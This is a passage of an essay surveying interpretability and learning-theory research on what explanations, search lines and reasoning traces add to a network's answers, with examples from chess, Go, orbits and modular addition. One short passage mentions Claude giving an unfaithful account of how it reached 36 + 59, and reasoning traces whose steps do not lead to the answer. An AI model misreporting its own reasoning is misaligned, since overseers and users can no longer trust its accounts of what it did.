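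In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether reading knowledge from a network's internals gives a unique result. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

There are several ways to compute XOR. One procedure checks whether at least one input is 1, then whether both are, and returns 1 if the first answer is yes and the second is no. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and returns 1 if either answer is yes. The two procedures always return the same output but use different intermediate steps.

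Researchers have a demanding test for whether a network follows a particular procedure. Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain neuron records whether both inputs are 1. She runs the network on 1 and 1, notes the neuron's activity, and sets the neuron to that activity during a run on 1 and 0. If she is right, the network should now return 0, as the procedure would if its answer to "Are both inputs 1?" were changed from no to yes. A procedure passes if every such swap has the predicted effect.

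Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate procedures on the XOR network. Both passed perfectly, and each passed in more than one place in the network. When they started from the network instead and looked for parts that could compute XOR without the rest, they found many, as well as several consistent interpretations of the same part. So even with complete access to a network and freedom to interfere with it, researchers may not be able to tell which procedure it follows.

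A natural reply is to choose the best explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit their data. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends three criteria above all for choosing between explanations of a network: simplicity, fruitfulness, and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would spoil it, which is Deutsch's own test of a good explanation.

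Such criteria will narrow the choice of explanation, but they may not reduce it to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that many incompatible explanations remain even after researchers keep only those that match the network's behaviour with as few parts as possible. It gives an example of two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so a preference for simplicity could not favour either. The paper doesn't deny that the network really follows one of them, but argues that evidence is still needed to say which.

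A second reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss themselves, is that an explanation may not have to be unique. It could be enough for an explanation to predict what the network will do and how it will respond to interference. This is a better answer for some learners than for others. A student who wants to learn XOR can learn it from either procedure, because both are correct, just as he can learn a theorem from either of two proofs. It doesn't matter to him if the network follows the other procedure, or if there is no fact about which one it follows.

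The same goes for concept vectors. Another vector might separate AlphaZero's good lines from its bad ones equally well, but that doesn't matter to a grandmaster who has learned to find moves like Qc1. Similarly, if fragment length does reveal Alzheimer's, it does so whether or not those nine features are the only correct account of Pleiades' internals. People can test what they learned on new positions in chess, or on new patients in medicine.

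An engineer who wants to remove a fault from the network, however, needs to know what will happen when he changes particular neurons. If two explanations put the same step in different neurons, they may predict different results from a change that nobody has tried, even if both have passed all the same tests so far.

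## Whether systems that agree on known cases differ on new ones

An engineer can choose between two explanations of a network by finding a change to the network for which they predict different results. Likewise, a learner can tell two systems apart by finding a question they answer differently. If systems with different internals always disagree on some question, then every difference in procedure is also a difference in predictions, as benelliott would expect. But a learner who has seen only questions on which two systems agree can't know whether they will disagree on others, or on which ones.

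One test is to take a system that predicts well and give it a new task that would be easy for someone who understood the old one.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses. This let astronomers predict their positions very accurately, but it didn't explain why planets move that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law about the force between a planet and the sun:

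F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like this law. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

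They then trained the network further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points and checked the network's answers for the rest. Someone who knew Newton's law would need very few examples, but the network's answers were poor. After training it on forces from thousands more solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's answers. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance.

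As a check, they gave the masses, positions and velocities directly to a much simpler method, which answers each new case by looking up the two most similar cases it has seen. The formula search recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times, so the task was possible. This method contained no more physics than the network did, and it succeeded because it had the right quantities to compare. The network's main problem may therefore have been that it had not worked out masses and distances in a form it could use for another task. A program that has to fit a short formula to inaccurate answers will probably find a different odd one in each sample, so the five formulas don't show that the network contains five laws of gravity.

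Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They took a network trained to predict moves from game records and retrained it to reconstruct the board. Even when the reconstructed board was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently learned only as much about the board as it needed to name a legal move, which was all its original training required.

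They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025, whose training text included a lot of physics. They gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without identifying the ten values as forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. A model that can recite a law may still fail to recognize where it applies, though newer models may do better.

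### Two networks that predict the same orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated these as unrelated symbols. The network therefore had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly, so it could hardly work out distances.

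Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, in a simpler setting with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. When a network could use a hundred positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from its activity almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, they could read the force almost perfectly and the dimensions of the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to predict the orbit with Newton's law because they give the planet's location and velocity.

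The Kepler-like network predicted orbits more accurately because it fits a curve to a hundred positions, so an error in any one of them matters less. Someone who compared the networks only by their accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore choose it. But if an asteroid knocked the planet onto a new path, a Newton-like network would have all the positions it needs to predict the new orbit after two steps, while most of the positions available to the Kepler-like network would still come from the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues also speculate that a network that has learned the force would do better in unfamiliar situations.

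### A hundred copies of one model

Those two networks received different amounts of information, but even copies of one model trained on the same examples can learn different things. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained a hundred copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of the small final part that produces the answer. On a standard test, all hundred scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average any two gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions.

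The researchers then tested the copies on questions such as whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". It doesn't, but a system that only checks whether both sentences contain the same words will get this wrong. The copies scored from 0% to 66.2% on these questions, where guessing would give 50%.

Well-chosen questions are enough to reveal how the copies differ, which supports the view that predictions are all there is to learn. But McCoy and colleagues chose those questions because they suspected that the copies were matching words.

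The copies' internals also contained evidence of the difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues sorted the same copies by whether they could gradually change one copy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into another's without losing accuracy along the way. This produced essentially the same groups as sorting the copies by their answers to the word-matching questions. But it doesn't show which group uses grammar, so somebody would still have to test a copy from each group on the doctor and lawyer example.

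### Two ways to add

Systems can follow different procedures even when they agree on every possible case. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap round at 59, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. Each number has 59 possible values, so there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums, and networks of two designs got all of them right.

Both networks place the numbers round a circle, but they use the circle differently. On an ordinary clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, the methods would work like this:

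- **Clock:** The network adds the angles. Ten hours is 300 degrees and three hours is 90, which makes 390, or 30 degrees past a full turn. That is 1 o'clock.
- **Pizza:** The network takes the point halfway between 10 and 3. This lies on the line that runs through the centre from 12:30 to 6:30, and so does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1, such as 9 and 4. The network only has to identify the line.

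The Pizza method has a weakness. The midpoint of two opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, is the centre of the circle, which is on every line. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause trouble. This affects the scores that the networks give to each possible answer c. If w is the angle between one number and the next, the scores are roughly

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

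Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both networks score c highest when it is the correct sum. But an extra factor in the Pizza network's score lowers it for the correct sum when a and b are nearly opposite. An observer can therefore tell the networks apart from their scores, but not from their final answers alone. Sternberg similarly used response times to work out how people search a list.

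The networks also respond differently when circles are removed. Each network uses several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, so that one circle can compensate for errors in another. With only three circles left, the Clock network still got every sum right, but the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain distances between a and b.

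Two later papers question whether the networks use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds a single, more abstract method in both, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that both designs use the same algorithm. The disagreement seems to be partly about how detailed a description of an algorithm should be.

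### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns a colour, so the picture records all of its outputs.

The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of fifteen pictures as parents, and the site made new pictures by varying the networks that generated the parents. After many generations, this produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout, gave it new random weights and trained it to match the skull's colour at every point. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the resulting skull looks identical to the original.

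The researchers could also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the original network, different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and the left and right halves share most of their calculations. In the copy, the pictures are patchy, and the two halves don't match until the final layer.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time and redrew the skull. Changing one of the original's weights opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink, but the picture still looked like a skull. Changing the copy's weights distorted the picture and nearly always spoiled its symmetry. They selected the examples in the paper, but they tried to choose typical ones and published all the rest.

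The copy is close to an ideal test of what answers alone can teach. It learned to reproduce every answer the original could give, but it didn't acquire the original's organisation. This may be because its training aimed at a finished picture. On Picbreeder, symmetry appeared long before the skull did, and the later pictures inherited it. Kumar and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that used Picbreeder's own algorithm to reproduce its pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks were larger and more complicated than the originals.

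Two papers suggest that the contrast is less absolute. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. This also produced a skull, which mostly still looked like a skull when the researchers changed the network's weights, although the network had no neat controls for the eyes or mouth. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised networks, but only for a narrow range of designs. So a student that learns only from answers may end up with a well-organised network, but matching the answers doesn't guarantee it.

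Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem as the copied skull, but their evidence for this is much less direct. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 could add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have learned a single way of counting, or only how to handle more cases separately, and we can't tell which from its correct answers.

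### Whether a chess network looks ahead

Researchers could describe the procedures they were comparing in the examples with pictures and sums, but they know less about how networks play chess. Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, combines a network with a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether Leela's network also works out later moves by itself.

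*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains that the network represents each of the 64 squares separately. Researchers can therefore replace the activity at one square with its activity in an altered position, the same kind of swap that Méloux and colleagues used on single neurons. If a square matters only because a piece will land there two moves later, and the swap changes the move the network recommends now, the network has probably taken the later move into account.

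Jenner and colleagues conclude that some form of look-ahead is important in many complicated tactical positions. They acknowledge that they don't know how this look-ahead works and didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. They also chose unusually complex positions, where look-ahead was most likely to matter.

Pattern recognition could also explain the same evidence. In a well-known trick, White gives up his queen next to the black king, a rook captures it, and a knight then gives checkmate because Black's own pieces block the king's escape. A player who has seen this often enough will think of the knight's final square at once, without calculating. A network that had memorised the pattern might also have activity at that square that affects its first move, so interfering with the square could change the move whether the network was looking ahead or recalling the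 pattern.

A network that looks ahead and one that relies on a memorised pattern should choose different moves when a position resembles the pattern but has an unusual detail, such as a distant bishop that can capture the knight. Look-ahead should detect the capture that the memorised pattern misses. But a network with enough patterns would have one for the bishop too, so the two may be hard to tell apart in practice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors, or general expectations about which moves are good, can override look-ahead in a chess network. If so, a network could work out the right continuation and still recommend a different move, and a student who saw only the recommendation would not learn the right continuation.

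Changing the starting position is another way to test for memorised patterns. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a random order, which makes memorised openings useless, but the rules and general principles stay almost the same. Lomasov and colleagues report that their grandmaster-level network is rated 2750 at standard chess but plays Chess960 more like an amateur. A student who had watched it only in standard games could easily have expected it to play both equally well.

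They also tested whether the network represents familiar concepts in the same way in both games. Experts collected 240 Chess960 positions, forty for each of six concepts. The researchers found a concept vector for each concept in standard positions and measured how often it could recognise the concept in each game. They then repeated the test with vectors that they had found using only Chess960 positions:

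| Concept | Standard vector, standard chess | Standard vector, Chess960 | Chess960 vector, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

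Lomasov and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy in Chess960 as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts. They describe the drop as 10–20%, but across their three methods it ranges from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The last column also weakens their interpretation. Vectors found in Chess960 do about as well there as the original ones, or worse, but they should do much better if the original ones failed only because the network represents the concepts differently in Chess960. The concepts may be harder to recognise in these positions, or forty examples may be too few. The drop in playing strength is better evidence, because it measures what the network does with a new position.

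### Which differences matter to a learner

Systems with different internals can agree on every case. The two addition networks agree on every possible sum, and so would a stored table of the 3,481 answers, which is a small version of Block's conversation machine. When there are few enough sums to check them all, a student who wants only the answers loses nothing by ignoring the procedure. But there are far more possible sentences, orbits and chess positions than anyone can check, so it is safer to assume that different procedures will disagree about some of them.

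When systems that agree on known cases differ on new ones, they differ in their predictions, and anyone can discover this by asking the right question. These examples support benelliott's account of what the difference is. They also support curi's account of how people find it, because the researchers who tested swapped sentences and planetary forces already had an idea of what the systems might have failed to learn.

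The skull example supports curi more clearly, because it fits his argument that two equally accurate theories can differ in how easy they are to change. But this difference matters only to someone who has the network and wants to modify it. A person who only looks at the picture gets the same thing from either network, and the copy trained on all the original's answers learned nothing beyond the picture.

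benelliott has the better case when a difference has no known consequence, such as the programmer's detour through 2n − n. But people can be wrong about which differences these are. Before anyone removed a circle from the addition networks, the choice between Clock and Pizza might have seemed just as unimportant. A learner can't investigate every internal difference in case it turns out to matter, so it makes sense to start with those that would change the answers to questions he expects to face.

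## How much an explanation can add in principle

A learner who can't ask every question has only a limited number of examples and whatever calculation the learner can do on them. An explanation may reduce the number of examples or the amount of calculation needed. How much it saves depends on what the learner already knows and how well the learner can calculate, and for one imaginary reasoner it saves nothing.

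### When an explanation adds nothing

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge an explanation by how much it improves the decisions of the person who receives it. In one of their examples, a doctor uses a patient's X-ray and a model's prediction to decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and skipping it is worth 0.5 either way, so the doctor should order one whenever she thinks the disease is more likely than not.

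Suppose that the X-ray x and the prediction ŷ lead an ideal doctor to a probability of 70%. A program then gives her an explanation z, a map of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is

P(disease | x, ŷ, z) = P(disease | x, ŷ) × P(z | x, ŷ, disease) / P(z | x, ŷ)

The program calculated the map from the X-ray and the prediction, so the same X-ray and prediction would give the same map whether or not the patient is ill. P(z | x, ŷ, disease) and P(z | x, ŷ) are therefore both 1, and she still puts the probability of disease at 70%. She makes the same decision, with the same expected value. Guo and colleagues prove this for every decision problem, using a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Their proof also covers summaries of a network's internal activity, as long as the input and the prediction determine them.

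The prediction is just as redundant for a doctor who has everything the model had, because the X-ray already determines what the model will predict. This ideal doctor is in the same position as benelliott's logically omniscient reasoner.

The proof assumes that the doctor knows exactly how often each kind of X-ray goes with the disease. A real doctor doesn't, and a model trained on many more patients than she will ever meet may have found a pattern she has never heard of. Some explanations show her the most similar patient in the training records. She may learn something new about medicine from that patient's case, whereas the ideal doctor in the proof already knows everything she could learn from such records.

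Still, the ideal doctor sets a limit. Guo and colleagues estimated from hospital records that using the available information perfectly would raise the average value of a biopsy decision by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a doctor could achieve by treating every patient alike. No explanation computed from the same information could improve decisions beyond this limit.

They also reanalysed two earlier studies in which people judged short texts with help from a model. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights carry no information about a review, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making people read more carefully. In the other study, people judged whether reviews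 of books and beer were favourable, and no kind of explanation changed their accuracy by more than 2 points. The explanations contained very little information that people weren't already using.

### When calculation is limited

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. In Claude Shannon's standard theory of information, the coded messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded ones, because someone with unlimited time could decode them, even though an ordinary reader would learn almost nothing from them.

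Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of prediction methods that a particular reader is able to use. He gives a probability to each possible value of some unknown Y, and his penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability he gave to the true value, the same logarithmic score that Yudkowsky recommends. H(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any method in V achieves without evidence, and H(Y | X) is the lowest it achieves with the evidence X. The usable information in X about Y is the difference:

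I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, usable information is the same as Shannon information. No calculation on a message can increase its Shannon information about anything else, but when V is more limited, decoding the message can increase its usable information.

For example, suppose a rule takes 64 random bits and returns the parity of eight of them, which is 1 if an odd number of the eight are 1 and 0 otherwise. A reader knows which eight bits matter but can use only seven bits to work out the answer. He can't do better than guessing, because he has to leave out at least one of the eight, and that bit is equally likely to make the answer 0 or 1. The input therefore gives him no usable information about the answer, even though it determines the answer completely.

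Now suppose someone computes the parity of the first four of the eight bits and gives it to the reader. The ideal reasoner would gain nothing, since the parity is computed from the input. But the reader now has only five numbers to combine, the parity and the remaining four bits, and can get every answer right. His usable information has risen from zero to one bit.

An engine's search lines do the same for a chess player who can see three moves ahead. The position already determines that he will lose a rook on the fourth move, but he can't see the loss until the engine's line brings him closer to it. A player who sees ten moves ahead learns nothing from the same line. The amount of usable information in an explanation therefore depends on who receives it, and curi was right that its worth depends on that person's weaknesses. Usable information also helps in comparing networks. Shannon's measure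 allows any translation from one network's activity to another's, however complicated, so *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) restricts which translations count.

Usable information assumes that the reader applies the best method within his limits. In the parity example, he could do this because he knew which eight bits mattered, but someone still learning the rule has to find them.

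### A rule with eight hidden positions

Suppose, then, that a student knows that the rule gives the parity of eight bits but not which eight. The number of possible sets is

64! / (8! × 56!) = 4,426,165,368

The base-2 logarithm of this number is 32.04, so the student needs about 32 more bits of information to predict every answer the rule will give.

Each answer is one bit, so there are 2³² = 4,294,967,296 possible sequences of 32 answers. That is about 131 million fewer than the number of sets, so some sets must lead to the same answers. The student therefore can't be sure of finding the rule with fewer than 33 questions, even if he chooses each one based on the answers so far.

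Random questions come close to this limit. Any two sets have different parities on exactly half of all inputs, so a random example should eliminate about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 36 examples, the expected number of wrong sets left is 4,426,165,368 / 2³⁶, or about 0.06. Although there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, the answers to 36 random ones will usually identify the rule, so in this case a small number of answers can replace an explanation.

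A student might instead receive a trace of the rule's eight running parities. The first entry is the bit at the first position the rule reads, the second is the parity of the first two bits, and so on up to the eighth, which is the answer. Each later bit is 0 if its entry matches the one before it and 1 if it differs, so he can recover all eight bits. The trace 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 means that the rule read the bits 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Each example now provides eight bits of information.

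To find the first position, the student crosses off every position whose bit differs from the first bit the rule read. Each random example removes about half of the remaining wrong positions. He does the same for the other seven steps. After twelve examples, the expected number of irrelevant positions that still match some step is 8 × 56 / 2¹², or about 0.11, so he knows the whole set about nine times out of ten. A student with twelve answers and no traces would still have about a million possible sets.

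If the student can choose the inputs, six traces are always enough. He numbers the positions from 0 to 63 and writes each number with six binary digits. In his first question, he sets the bit at each position to the first digit of that position's number. In the second, he uses the second digit, and so on. If the rule's third step reads 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 over the six questions, that step must read position 37, because 37 is 100101 in binary.

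| What the student gets | Examples | How he finds the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on random inputs | about 36 | Tests billions of possible sets |
| Answers on random inputs | about 70 | Solves simultaneous equations |
| Answers on inputs he chooses | 63 | Sets one bit to 1 at a time |
| Traces on random inputs | about 12 | Crosses off positions |
| Traces on inputs he chooses | 6 | Reads off each position in binary |

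These numbers support both sides of the dispute. The 32 bits are all there is to know about the rule's outputs, and answers alone can supply all of them, as benelliott would expect. But with traces, the student needs only a third as many random examples and can work out the bits with pencil and paper. If he has only answers, collecting more of them makes the work easier. With 36 he needs a computer to test whole sets, while with 70 he can treat each answer as an equation and solve them all by ordinary algebra.

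The traces also show the order in which the rule reads its positions. Eight positions have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so the order adds another 15.3 bits. These bits are information about the system rather than its outputs. Parity doesn't depend on order, so no number of answers would reveal them, just as none would reveal the programmer's detour through 2n − n. A student who wants to predict the rule's answers can ignore them, but an engineer would need them to work out what the program will print if it breaks down after five steps.

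The advantage of traces grows with the number of steps. If the rule uses a hundred positions out of a million, the student would need at least 1,469 questions with answers alone, because there are about 2¹⁴⁶⁸ possible sets of positions. With traces on inputs he chooses, he would need 20, because twenty binary digits are enough to number a million positions.

### How the gap grows with the length of the reasoning

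Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, study the same comparison for a much wider range of rules. Each rule adds one symbol to the end of a string, T times in a row, much as a language model writes text. The last symbol is the answer, and the added symbols together are the trace. The learner has to predict the answers for new inputs from the same source as the examples.

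The VC dimension, d, measures how varied the possible step rules are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, rules of the form "output 1 if the number is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule outputs 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one.

The number of examples enough to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to T × d when learning from answers alone, but only to d × log T when learning from traces. If d is 10 and T, the number of steps in the rule, is 1,000, that is roughly 10,000 answers or 100 traces, ignoring constants. For some families of rules, no learning method can guarantee good accuracy with far fewer answers. Given fewer than T × d / 2 answers, any method will usually be wrong on at least a quarter of new inputs for some rule in the family.

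*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares a student who sees only a great mathematician's polished proofs with one who also sees the examples she tested and the approaches she abandoned. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran prove that the number of traces needed doesn't have to grow with T at all. However, their guarantee includes a factor that can be far larger than d for some families, so it is most useful when the reasoning is very long. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) obtains a similar result for learners who must answer each question before seeing the correct trace, though under a stricter condition on the step rules.

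Hanneke and colleagues studied how the number of answers a student needs, when it sees only answers, grows with the number of reasoning steps, T. They found that almost any rate is possible, from no growth to growth in proportion to T. For some families of rules, a student can learn a thousand-step rule from about as many answers as a one-step rule, so a trace isn't valuable just because the reasoning is long.

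Joshi and colleagues think that traces may help most by reducing the computation needed to learn, rather than the number of examples. A learner with traces only has to find a rule that fits each single step, while a learner with answers alone must also guess the steps in between. In one family of rules they study, each new bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last few bits is high enough. A computer can learn these rules quickly from traces. As with the coded messages, a moderate number of answers also contains all the necessary information, but no fast method can learn the rules from answers if some standard assumptions from cryptography are correct.

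### How much one trace is worth

Both bounds are about whole families of rules, and they don't specify how much a student gains from each trace. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this by how quickly traces rule out wrong rules. Suppose a wrong rule gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs, but its trace differs from the true rule's on half of all inputs. A student who sees only answers needs 299 random examples to bring the chance that the wrong rule fits them all below 5%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A student who also sees traces needs five, since 0.5⁵ is about 0.03.

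Their measure is based on the rival that is hardest to rule out. If h* is the true rule and ε is the error that the student is willing to accept, the CoT information is

I(ε) = the minimum of −ln P(h and h* give the same trace and the same answer)

over all the rules h that give the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of inputs. If there are N possible rules and the student accepts a probability δ of failure, then

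m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples are enough. With answers alone, the corresponding formula has roughly ε in place of I(ε). Altabaa and colleagues prove that I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so correct traces can't make the guarantee worse for a given number of rules. If the traces have nothing to do with the answers, the student gains nothing from them. If every trace contains a complete statement of the rule, I(ε) is infinite and one example is enough.

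One test of the theory used finite automata, simple machines with a few internal states. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving to a new state with each symbol, and its answer depends on its final state. The trace is the list of states it passes through. For strings of ten symbols, the formula implied that a student would need about 600 times fewer examples with traces, and in simulations the reduction was between 100 and 1,000 times. For a rule that repeatedly compares weighted sums of bits, the formula implied a sixfold reduction, and the simulations gave about a fivefold one. Such a large difference between two simple kinds of rule suggests that there is no typical figure to expect for chess or medicine.

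The formula can also fail to show a real advantage. In the parity example, the rival that is hardest to rule out uses seven of the right positions and one wrong one. It gives the same trace whenever the wrong position holds the same bit as the right one it replaces, which is half the time, so I(ε) is ln 2, the same as for answers alone. If the student accepts a 10% risk of failure, the formula gives 36 examples for answers and 51 for traces, because with traces it counts every order as a separate rule. About twelve traces are actually enough, because most wrong sets are ruled out after two or three, while the formula treats every rival as if it were the hardest one.

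### What the traces have to be like

All these guarantees assume that the traces are the true intermediate steps of a procedure that leads to the answers, and that this procedure is among those the learner considers. Altabaa and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. If some rule fits all the answers but no rule fits any of the traces, a learner who tries to match the traces has no way to choose between rules and would do better to learn from the answers alone.

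The theorems require the steps in a trace to lead to the answer, but the system itself need not have followed them. A hundred traces like Claude's unfaithful account of 36 + 59 would all fit one rule for addition, so a pupil could learn from them as well as the theory predicts. But no rule for cosines would fit a collection of traces like Claude's in the cosine problem, because their steps don't lead to the answer.

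The student also needs the steps in every trace to come from the same procedure. If the parity program read its eight positions in a new random order each time, every trace would still be correct, but he couldn't compare the first steps of different examples. He would learn from each trace only how many of the eight bits were 1, which is about 2.5 bits of information on average instead of eight. Sixteen or seventeen random examples would usually still determine the set of positions, but he would again have to test whole sets instead of ruling out individual positions.

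*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) proves that mixing procedures can do much more damage than this. It considers two sources that always agree on the answer but reach it by different steps, where the question determines which source provides the trace. The learner knows which source wrote each trace, so he can learn a separate rule from each. But he has tested each rule only on that source's questions, so he may not be able to tell which rule to trust on a new question. Under cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can learn to answer reliably in the worst case, even though either source alone would be easy to learn from.

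Real collections of reasoning are often mixed in this way. MathInstruct, a set of worked mathematics problems for training language models, combines thirteen sources, some with solutions in words and others with solutions as computer programs. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* also shows that a learner can avoid the difficulty if it can choose which source to query as it goes along. It can then learn efficiently, and the number of traces it needs from each source doesn't grow with the desired accuracy.

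A chess coach's remark about dark squares is closer to a statement of the rule itself than to a trace, because it doesn't list the steps that lead to a particular move. Someone who knew the eight hidden positions could read them out, and the student would have all 32 bits at once. The theory assumes that the student can understand and apply what he is told, which is easy with eight numbers and much harder with the coach's remark.

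## What people learn from an AI's answers, search lines and reasons

Since the 1980s, chess players have had something close to Deutsch's oracle for positions with only a few pieces. An endgame database lists every such position and records who wins with best play and in how many moves. To find the best move, a player looks up the position each legal move leads to and picks the most favourable. The answers are always right, but they come without reasons because the computer found them by starting from every checkmate and working backward one move at a time.

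In 1983, the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a database for the chess ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. Contrary to the accepted view, it showed that the bishops generally win if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Grandmasters could then have learned the winning method, but according to *A Database as a Second*, an article about this ending, endgame databases have had little effect on how grandmasters play.

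The article describes one exception. At the 1992 tournament in Linares, Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game in a position that could lead to two bishops against a knight. Timman prepared by studying publications on the computer's analysis of the ending, and won. He couldn't consult the database during play, so he probably remembered something useful from his preparation. We can't tell from one game what that was, or whether he would have won without it. He had also studied analysis that other people had selected and published, which is easier to learn from than a list of every position.

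The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard that a bare database may well fail. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, explain that Michie called machine learning "ultra-strong" if people perform a task measurably better after receiving the rules that the machine has learned. They express the benefit as a subtraction:

effect of the explanation = C(with explanation) − C(examples alone)

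Here C is people's average accuracy on new cases. If people who studied only examples get 60% right and people who also received the rules get 75%, the effect is 15 percentage points. A negative effect means the explanation lowered accuracy. The effect measures what an explanation adds to answers only if both groups see the same examples with the same answers, and few studies of human learners meet that condition.

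### Korean professionals before and after AlphaGo

Go professionals have provided far more data than any laboratory experiment, though nobody assigned them to groups. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, they could study the moves in its published games and discuss their purpose, but they couldn't use the program. They could use open-source programs such as Leela Zero, released on 25 October 2017. For any position a player entered, Leela Zero showed several candidate moves, the probability of winning after each one, and the moves it predicted would follow.

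Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used these two dates to compare learning from an AI's moves with learning from what they call its reasoning processes. They collected 1,357,523 moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each position, Leela Zero chose its own move and then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player had made:

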